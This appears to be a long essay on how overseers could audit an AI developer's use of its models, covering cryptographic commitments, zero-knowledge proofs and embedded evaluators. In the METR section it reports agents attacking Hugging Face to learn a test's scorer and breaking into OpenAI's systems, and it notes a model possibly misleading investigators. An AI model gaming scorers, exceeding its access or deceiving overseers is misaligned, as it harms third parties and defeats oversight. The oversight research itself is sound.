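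IMMACULATE, a scheme for AI services described in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, also combines commitments with sampling. The provider ties all of its requests to a hash chain and produces a full cryptographic proof for a random few, showing that the model computed those answers correctly. These proofs take a lot of computation, so proving one request in a thousand cuts that computation about a thousandfold, but it gives the auditor only a statistical guarantee. This would support an identity claim, since a provider that often substituted another model would probably get caught, but it doesn't check what anyone asked the model to do. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of work that combines AI with cryptography and blockchains, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) conclude that the wider field is still in the very early stages of meaningful integration.

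### Committing to the rules as well

An overseer often wants to know whether an organisation followed its own rules. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) calls this procedural regularity, meaning that an authority makes its decisions under announced rules and applies them consistently in every case. The paper discusses computer systems that grant visas, choose taxpayers to audit and select air passengers for searches.

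Kroll and colleagues argue that getting such authorities to publish their rules or source code, which is the usual demand, is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Publishing the rule for choosing tax audits would help tax cheats. Publishing the rule for airport searches wouldn't settle a passenger's doubts, because she could still wonder whether an official singled her out on a whim. The researchers propose instead that authorities declare how a system will work before using it, and that overseers verify afterwards that it worked that way. Commitments are one of the tools they suggest for this, and they show how the US State Department could use such tools to redesign its visa lottery. They also argue for building these checks in from the start, because the techniques available to a system's designers are far more powerful than those that can be added later.

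In the running example, the developer would commit on 1 July to the model's standing instructions, the list of requests that need approval and the names of the officers who can approve them. The developer couldn't then produce a more lenient policy in October and claim that it had applied all summer.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good. If the developer's policy lets the chief executive approve his own requests, he can abuse the system without breaking the policy.

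### Sealed surveillance orders in American courts

Surveillance offers the closest precedent for overseeing powerful users of secret tools. American police and prosecutors use court orders to obtain people's data from technology companies, and judges often seal those orders. Companies frequently can't tell the people whose data was requested, and many judges forget to unseal the orders when the reason for secrecy has passed. Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts, and the public knows this only because Google chose to release the figures.

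Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, proposed attaching a public cover sheet to each sealed order, giving basic facts such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, took up his idea and designed a system that would allow more checking while disclosing less. Everyone involved posts to a shared append-only ledger:

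1. The judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it, along with at least the date when the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company and posts a commitment to the request. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that the request matches a judge's order while revealing nothing else about either.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and compares the request with the agency's commitment. It then hands over the data, and posts a commitment to what it supplied and a proof that this stayed within the order.
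4. At intervals, the courts jointly calculate statistics, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times. They use secure multi-party computation, so no court sees another's figures.

Members of the public can check every proof and see when each seal is due to expire. They can then ask for the order and compare it with the commitment. If a court refuses to release an order, the refusal becomes public, according to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*.

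Frankle and colleagues assume that courts will follow the procedure but that agencies and companies might cheat. They give the example of a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, no judge would have posted a commitment matching the forged orders, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof.

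They tested the cryptography on simulated data, using a computer with 16 processor cores. Adding up figures from 1,000 judges, roughly the size of the federal judiciary, took less than 20 seconds once the courts had sent in their inputs. Counting how many judges exceeded a threshold could take tens of minutes for a few hundred judges, but that is acceptable for a report that comes out once or twice a year. Each proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create. An agency could also hide which order it was relying on by proving only that the request matched one of 1,000 recent orders. Checking such a proof took about a third of a second.

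So speed was not the obstacle to adoption. According to MIT News, the team was exploring in 2018 whether to build a prototype with individual federal judges, but no court is publicly known to have adopted the system since.

The courts still rely on ordinary reporting, which has serious gaps. Ng reports in *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight* that the official Wiretap Report listed 3,554 phone wiretaps for 2014, while phone companies reported receiving 10,712 orders. According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, even the local federal prosecutors could not list every surveillance case filed there, because other parts of the Justice Department had applied for orders without telling them. A ledger of commitments would at least have given them a full list. In 2029, the courts will publish their first count of wiretaps that use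 spyware, according to Digital Trends' *U.S. courts will now make government use of spyware tools public*.

The court system translates fairly well to the developer's government customers. The approving officers would act as the judge, the unit that writes the instruction as the agency, and the developer as the company. The system could also help where contracts forbid the developer to retain data. If the contract allowed it, the developer could keep a commitment to each instruction while the customer kept the text. That commitment would expose any later change to the text.

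The scheme fits a developer's internal use of AI much less well. Frankle and colleagues rely on the agency and the company watching each other, since either could report the other to a judge for logging dishonestly. They admit that the two could collude to log nothing or a consistent set of lies. Their last resort is the trial, where a judge can ask whether investigators properly logged the evidence before the court. When the developer's own executives use the model, the people who request, approve and run the work all have the same employer. A list of the president's critics is also unlikely ever to become evidence in a trial.

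The timing of ledger entries could also reveal secrets. Frankle and colleagues warn that in an area with little crime, just learning that a judge has approved surveillance might alert a gang. They suggest that judges post through a higher court or sign anonymously as members of a group. Similarly, a burst of commitments from a government hacking unit could reveal that an operation has begun. Publishing one root a day for the whole log would hide the burst, but the developer could then rewrite each day's entries until that day's root was published.

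Governments may also worry that a rival could copy the ledger now and break the commitments in thirty years. For national security uses, Frankle and colleagues recommend commitments that reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. Their prototype used an ordinary hash, which doesn't give this guarantee.

### Signed approvals

An authorisation claim needs evidence of who approved a request and when. For the rule that two named officers approve every request to break into a foreign network, the committed log could work as follows.

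The unit writes its request, and the software makes a commitment to it. Both officers read the request and sign the commitment, and their signatures go into the log. The server starts the job only after checking the signatures, then records the start in a later log entry.

If the regulator selects that job, the developer opens the entries for the request, the approvals and the start. The regulator checks that both signatures are valid, that they belong to officers on the list the developer committed to on 1 July, and that the approvals come before the start in the log. Without a commitment, two cooperative officers could sign approvals in October for everything that happened in August. The commitment prevents this because the August roots would already be public.

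The evidence about timing is only as precise as the publishing schedule. If the developer publishes a root each midnight, it could run a job at ten in the morning, obtain the signatures at six in the evening and then order the entries as if the signatures had come first. Publishing hourly would leave less time for this, but would reveal more about when the system is busy.

Someone might also steal an officer's key. Sigsum, a design for logging signatures, makes every use of a key visible so that its owner can notice a signature she never made. The officer would have to check the log regularly and be willing to report any misuse.

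A recent American case shows how an organisation can get round an approval rule. Since 2024 the law has required sign-off, a written justification and a record when analysts search foreign-intelligence data for Americans' messages. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays press reports about a secret ruling by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in March 2026. The court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach these messages without sign-off, justification or a record. Eight days after the ruling, a government fact sheet credited the FBI with 98.9% compliance. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which is strongly critical of the administration, says the filtered searches escaped audit because agencies did not log them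 as queries.

Frankle and colleagues had suggested extending their system to this court, which has said that it has no independent means of checking whether agencies obey its orders. Signed approvals would have helped the court check the logged queries, but not the filtered searches, which the agencies did not treat as queries. The developer's commitment on 1 July would therefore also have to define a request in a way that covers every tool through which anyone can send the model an instruction.

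## The case for zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes an entry in the log, but someone still has to open and read the entry to check it. If the entry is an order to break into a foreign network, a government may refuse the check solely because someone would have to read the order. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could show that the entry obeys a rule without revealing the entry.

Cryptographers who favour this approach want assurance that doesn't depend on a chip maker's keys or an inspector's discretion. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, argues that among methods for checking which model answered a request, only cryptographic proofs rest solely on cryptographic assumptions. Anyone can check such a proof years later without the model's weights, so a court in 2036 could do so even if the chip maker had gone out of business. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* acknowledges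 that an overseer must still trust the mathematics and the link between the proof and the files it covers.

### A small proof with small numbers

Suppose an approving officer wants to prove she holds a private key without revealing the key. The cryptographer Claus Schnorr published a method for this in 1989. In the example below, "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23.

The officer's private key is *x* = 7. Her public key, which everybody knows, is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. With numbers this small, anyone could find *x* by trying every possibility. Real private keys have dozens of digits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover them with ordinary computers.

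1. The officer picks a secret random number, *k* = 4, and sends the regulator *t* = 2⁴ mod 23 = 16.
2. The regulator replies with a random challenge from 0 to 10, say *c* = 3.
3. The officer sends back *s* = *k* + *cx* = 4 + 21 = 25, which she reduces to 3 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.
4. The regulator checks that 2ˢ equals *t* × 13ᶜ. On the left, 2³ is 8. On the right, 16 × 13³ is 35,152, which also leaves 8.

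A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties, and this one has them all.

Completeness means an honest prover convinces the checker. The officer's answer always passes the check because 2ᵏ⁺ᶜˣ equals 2ᵏ × (2ˣ)ᶜ.

Soundness means that a cheater almost never convinces the checker. If the officer could answer two different challenges after sending the same *t*, she could subtract one answer from the other and calculate the key, *x*. An impostor who doesn't know the key can therefore prepare for only one challenge, and succeeds one time in 11. With full-sized numbers, the chance is negligible.

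Zero knowledge means that the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true. The regulator could have written the exchange without the officer, by choosing *c* = 3 and *s* = 3 first, then working out that *t* has to be 16. Invented exchanges look exactly like real ones, so the regulator can't learn the key from a real one. This holds as long as the regulator picks its challenges at random.

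The officer can produce the proof without the regulator taking part. She hashes her first message and uses the result as the challenge, which works because she can't control what the hash will be. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

In a large system, a failure of completeness can also damage zero knowledge. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that if an honest service sometimes fails to produce a proof, those failures may depend on hidden parts of the calculation and so leak information about them. Song aims for at most about one failure in a million replies.

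### Turning a model's calculation into a proof

The developer starts by publishing a commitment to the model's weights. Every later proof refers to it, so the developer can't use different weights without the checker noticing.

It then writes the model's calculation as constraints, equations that hold only if each step is correct. Most of a language model's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Checking each multiplication separately would take far too long, so proof systems check many at once.

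Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a check that also works on a tiny example. Suppose matrix *X* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *W* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the developer claims that their product *Y* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random number *z*, say 2, and combines the entries of *Y* into a single number:

19 + 22*z* + 43*z*² + 50*z*³ = 19 + 44 + 172 + 400 = 635

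It then calculates what that number should be from *X* and *W*:

(1 + 3*z*²)(5 + 6*z*) + (2 + 4*z*²)(7 + 8*z*) = 13 × 17 + 18 × 23 = 635

If any entry in *Y* were wrong, the two results could agree for at most three values of *z*, and a real system chooses *z* from an enormous range. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 34 million steps. The check alone doesn't hide anything, so the proof system has to run it on sealed values.

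Some steps in a model use operations other than addition and multiplication. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into probabilities. Proof systems usually handle such steps with a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the developer proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

All of this arithmetic uses whole numbers, but AI models normally use decimals, and the rounding can change with the hardware or the number of requests the system handles at once. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a whole-number version that fixes every rounding decision. The numbers also have to stay small, because Sable keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime of about 2.1 billion. A total that reaches the prime starts again from zero, like the hours on a clock. A cheating developer could use this to make a false equation appear true, so Solberg limits every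 quantity.

The company then has to run the whole-number version for its customers, because the proof covers only that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two newer models, scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests fell by less than two percentage points.

### Three statements the developer could prove

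The statement researchers have studied most is "this committed model produced this output". Proving it supports a claim about which model gave a single answer, and the proof can also cover the standing instructions, since they are part of the model's input. However, *Show Me You Comply* warns of a deployment gap, where a company could keep producing valid proofs about the approved model while using another one in its service. To prevent this, the company would have to tie every answer it gives to the approved model, or run its service on hardware that attests to its software.

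A proof that a committed log satisfies a given rule is closer to what most overseers want. Frankle and colleagues' court-order system used proofs of this kind. *Show Me You Comply* supplies some of what such a proof needs, since its framework can prove that an input belongs to a committed set and can add further conditions as extra equations. This approach would suit an authorisation claim well. For each request to break into a foreign network, the developer would prove that the log contains two valid signatures, that both belong to officers on the committed list, and that both were made before the job started.

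Claims about the content of requests are harder to prove, because no equation defines a request for a hidden loyalty. The developer could commit to an AI model that classifies requests, run it on every entry in the log and prove that it returned "no" each time. For ten million entries, this would take ten million proofs. They would show what the classifier returned, but not whether it was correct. The developer would also have to be the one running the classifier, so its staff could learn which wordings get past it.

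The last statement is "this model was trained on this committed data". It matters because a hidden loyalty would be in the developer's next model. If the developer could prove that the new model learned only from committed data, somebody could search that data for signs of the loyalty. ZkAudit, a 2024 system, lets a company prove facts about a model's training and its data while hiding both. According to *Show Me You Comply*, ZkAudit works on an image classifier and a recommender system, and can check for censorship or copyrighted material.

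Proofs of training for language models are at an earlier stage. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that one such system, VeriLoRA, covers only a training method that adjusts a small part of a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but for a challenge of only 512 tokens, while large models train on trillions.

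These systems all prove claims about models, and none of this work reports a proof that a real log of AI use satisfied a rule.

### How much a proof costs

zkLLM, published in 2024, could handle language models with up to 13 billion parameters, and took up to 15 minutes to do so. Jin and colleagues cite that as the cost of producing a single token. They put the overhead of such systems at thousands of times the cost of running the model normally, and conclude that proofs are impractical for large models. Their own design records the calculation as it happens and later repeats randomly chosen parts of it inside an enclave.

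*zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, focused on a smaller model, GPT-2, and Solberg gives its proving time as about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested another system, DeepProve, on the largest of three GPT-2 models and measured a proving time of nearly nine minutes for 16 tokens. Wang's system is designed for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but Wang timed only separate components. The one that encodes the positions of words took more than five hours.

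Two systems from late 2026, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, are much faster. The FlashProve figures below come from Solberg's comparison, and the zkLLM measurements come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
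| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | about 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | – | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB (141 MB) | 19 seconds | No |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to run it. Song puts FlashProve's proving time on one GPU at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to read the same text. These overheads are still large, but Jin and colleagues' figure of "thousands of times" is out of date.

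The last column of the table matters for an audit because, as Allen and colleagues warn, people in the cryptocurrency world often call a proof "ZK" when it is only short and easy to check. Solberg says that Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Its proofs reveal some values from inside the calculation, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reveal a secret model's weights. As it stands, Sable suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

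FlashProve hides the weights, and its designers used proof-checking software to confirm the protocol's mathematics, though not the code that implements it. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply. If the company cut a reply short, the shortened version would still pass verification.

Proofs can be much smaller. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a model into parts and produces a proof of 3.2 to 3.7 kB for each, regardless of the part's size, so the proof's size reveals little about the model's design. The timings published so far are for parts much smaller than those in a modern large model.

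### Ten million proofs

Suppose the developer used Sable to prove every answer its model gave during the quarter, and that each instruction and its reply totaled 4,096 tokens. This is more than the 200 tokens assumed earlier for a log entry because the proof also has to cover the model's reasoning and reply.

At 6.4 cents each, ten million proofs would cost $640,000. Generating them would take about 117 GPUs three months, storing them would take 1.4 petabytes, and the regulator would need 24 processor cores running all quarter to check them. A large AI company could afford this. But its best model probably has far more than 32 billion parameters, which would raise the cost. Ten million of these proofs would also reveal the model's weights hundreds of times over.

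Proving only a random sample of answers is far cheaper. By the same arithmetic as for opened entries, 3,000 proofs would probably catch a developer that secretly used another model for 0.1% of its answers. They would cost $192 and take one GPU just over three days. With a zero-knowledge system, nobody would have to read the sampled instructions, which removes one of the main objections to opening entries at random. A sample would still probably miss a single forbidden instruction.

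A content claim therefore needs full coverage, and FlashProve may suit it better than its default setting suggests. A classifier that answers "yes" or "no" produces only one token, so a proof of one token is enough. If each log entry and the question about it fit into 1,024 tokens, 12 NVIDIA H100 GPUs running at the published speed could prove all ten million answers within the quarter, and the proofs would take up 188 terabytes. FlashProve's commitment to the weights can cover at most 688,127 batches, so at 24 entries a batch the developer would need a new commitment during the second quarter.

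This estimate doesn't account for FlashProve having to hide the log entry as well as the weights, or for the developer having to prove that each text given to the classifier was the one in the committed log. The developer's proof would require proving hashes, which probably takes little time. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds for one hashing step, although that figure covers only part of the proof.

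Another way to save money is to prove only random parts of each calculation. FlashProve-Next, which is by the independent researcher Song and separate from Anthropic's system, does this so that companies can keep running their models with ordinary decimals. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words in a reply, and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10% would make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

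Song's settings are meant to catch companies that save money by using a cheaper model, and the design explicitly doesn't protect against small changes to a reply. This is reasonable for a customer who wants the model she paid for, but an official hiding an abuse might need to change only a few words.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a different method. The company commits to every value in the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens the values along a randomly chosen path through the model. The client can check the result in about 12 milliseconds, but each check reveals some of the model's weights.

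*Show Me You Comply* addresses when full zero-knowledge auditing is worth the overhead. Its framework, ZKMLOps, organises the proofs into a repeatable audit, and its main example is a bank that must show it used an approved model to calculate a credit score. For a small credit model with 7,800 parameters, a proof took about 0.7 seconds, roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model. Proofs for image classifiers with up to 3.5 million parameters took just under eight seconds.

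The paper recommends full proofs when an auditor asks about a single case, isn't present when the company makes the proof, and wants evidence they can still verify months later without trusting a chip maker. It recommends proofs of a sample for a continuous stream of requests, and enclaves where the auditor is willing to trust the hardware. The researchers tested models far smaller than any that could read the developer's log, but newer figures support the same conclusions. A court investigating one order could reasonably demand a full proof about it, while a regulator checking for model substitution across all answers would get most of the benefit from a sample.

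### Searching a log that stays hidden

In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does the computing, so it has to see the regulator's search terms. Secure multi-party computation avoids this. The developer would split each log entry into random-looking shares and send one share to each of several computers, run by, say, itself, the regulator and a court. The regulator would split its search terms in the same way. The computers would work on the shares and reconstruct only the final answer, so no party would see another's material unless some of them colluded. The computers would all have to be online at once, and *Show Me You Comply* reports that they may exchange megabytes to gigabytes of data for one run of a model. One system it describes, Priveri, took 22.1 seconds to produce a single token with a model of seven billion parameters. At that speed, 28 such groups of computers would need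 the whole quarter to give a one-word answer about each of the ten million entries. The method also doesn't prove that the developer supplied the real log, so the parties would have to check the shares against the developer's earlier commitment.

Homomorphic encryption would need less cooperation during the search. The developer would encrypt the log and give it to the regulator, who could search it without decrypting anything or telling the developer what the search was for. The answer would also be encrypted. If only the developer held the key, it would see the answer first and could lie about it, so it would have to share the key or prove that it had decrypted the answer correctly. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have already applied both methods to language models. But by NCC Group's estimate, the extra computation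 makes an AI search of the whole encrypted log impractical for now. Counting the entries with a particular label takes much less computation, and an overseer who trusts no chip maker might find it worth doing.

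## The case for trusted intermediaries

Enclaves and proofs both require the overseer to decide what to look for before anyone searches the log. If the developer's staff misuse the model in a way nobody anticipated, the search finds nothing and the proof still passes. Trusted intermediaries are people or bodies that see confidential material and pass on only agreed conclusions. Their supporters argue that competent people with real access would notice such misuse. They can read an odd entry, ask whoever wrote it what it meant, and then change what they are looking for.

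*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* makes a similar point about training data. An outsider who can only ask whether a dataset contains a particular item may catch a copyright violation, but probably can't explore the data for every kind of harmful content. The same limit applies to a log of instructions. Suppose one entry reads "Apply the March settings to the succession project." No search for hidden loyalties would match it, but an inspector could ask what the project was and open the settings.

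*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Contracts and professional penalties keep those people from disclosing it. The paper argues that AI companies could accept similar inspections. It was led by AVERI, the institute that took part in the double-blind test of Gemini.

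However, inspectors can't read everything. About 185 people working full-time would need the whole quarter to read the developer's ten million instructions at 30 seconds each. A team of six could read about 3% of them in that time. The approach therefore depends on the inspectors' judgement about where to look, and on their freedom to look there.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The fullest public example comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine the agents' records at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what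 they saw and the terms of their access.

The researchers spent six days there over three visits. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched instead for agents that had used the message board, found 1,196 transcripts, and invited the team back. An overseer limited to the original search would have seen less than a quarter of the final set.

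The team then tested how complete the new records were by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this sample, it estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but only slightly more than 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had gaps.

The researchers also corrected a misunderstanding by going back. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually one that had organised much of the work. A fixed program that counted mentions of the term would have repeated the mistake.

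OpenAI set the scope of METR's review, which concentrated on one week and excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* notes that the whole episode, which OpenAI's own report covers in less depth, lasted two months.

The records were also too long for three people to read, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. The model made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately. METR's chief scientist told The Indian Express that the model was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

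METR took no payment, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. OpenAI let METR quote only 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning word for word, so METR paraphrased others from its private report, which contained more than 100. The two organisations tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction, and METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

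The investigation was mainly about what the agents did on their own initiative, not what people told them to do. One of METR's questions concerned instructions, and METR concluded that nearly all of the agents, if not all, had started with an ordinary task from the hacking test. METR could support this small claim about content because it had the transcripts. But those instructions came from a test, so OpenAI had little reason to hide them. An inspector's request to read what the chief executive had asked the model to do would be much less welcome.

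### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. Six days later Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

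The audited company therefore chose the evaluator and is paying it. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic considers this arrangement temporary and thinks pooled or government funds should eventually replace its own. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter with stricter conditions. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it anything that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, because Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have had a joint business group since December 2025.

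METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but AFP reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Few people understand these systems well, and many of them have worked with or for the companies, so an overseer who excluded everyone with a connection might have nobody competent left to appoint.

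Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between a company and its auditor. They also propose standard contracts, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and requiring someone other than the audited company to pay for the more demanding audits. They also recommend a public body, modelled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the United States, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would not by itself stop a company from getting rid of a good auditor.

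A company can drop an evaluator by not inviting them back when their contract ends. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that while editing the OpenAI report it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that these concerns influenced some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions.

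A safer design for the developer in the example would have a court or legislature appoint the inspector for a fixed term, with funding the developer can't withhold. The inspector would need a right to return, because METR received its most useful records on its third visit.

### What evaluators may read

Anthropic promised its embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They would watch models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, speak directly to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This access is much wider than that of an evaluator who tests a finished model from outside. If it extended to internal uses, it could also cover the approvals and instructions needed to audit those uses. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

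In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, desks at its offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, partly to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. They can see some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models. Their tasks are fairly specific:

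- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and both sides intend to follow this with a broader assessment in early 2027.
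- Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had committed to far more.

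Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit of use. One of the four claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and its evidence includes monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Such records might also show what employees asked the models to do. But because the agreement focuses on model behaviour, Apollo would have little reason to pursue an employee's improper request if it came across one.

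Access rules also have to prevent evaluators from taking secrets with them. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test its monitoring of AI agents. They had access to internal code and documents, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that someone accompanied them on site and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

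These measures protect the company's privacy but reduce the evaluators' privacy. An employee who watches an evaluator open files from one office learns which office is under suspicion. If the company supplies the laptop, it may be able to learn the same thing from the laptop's records.

### What evaluators may publish

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' sources said both companies were seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. One source said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

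Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text. A person with knowledge of earlier reviews told Reuters that such terms still cause arguments because the details a company most wants to protect are often the ones that show how risky its model is.

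The July test at OpenAI had some of the strictest terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future.

Apollo's agreement is more permissive. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the missing material weakens its case. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

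The right to report a refusal would be particularly useful in an audit of how AI is used. A government customer could reasonably forbid an inspector to name a target, and sometimes to say which agency was involved. It would have a weaker case for forbidding the sentence "I asked for the approvals for 14 requests and received 11." That sentence contains no operational detail, but a legislature could learn from it roughly how much is missing.

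### AVERI's four assurance levels

Readers of an audit also need to know how thorough the auditors were. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of a company's safety and security. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system from outside, with some internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
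| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Several systems, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews with staff | Long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud, hidden systems |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, any process or decision, relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
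| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

In January 2026 the first level was already possible, and the researchers expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They recommend the first level for all developers of highly capable models and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

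The levels are meant to reduce what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which auditors judge a whole company by one part of it. For example, they might find the public product well controlled while a customer runs a modified copy in its own data centre. They might also approve a system whose settings later change, even though the model stays the same.

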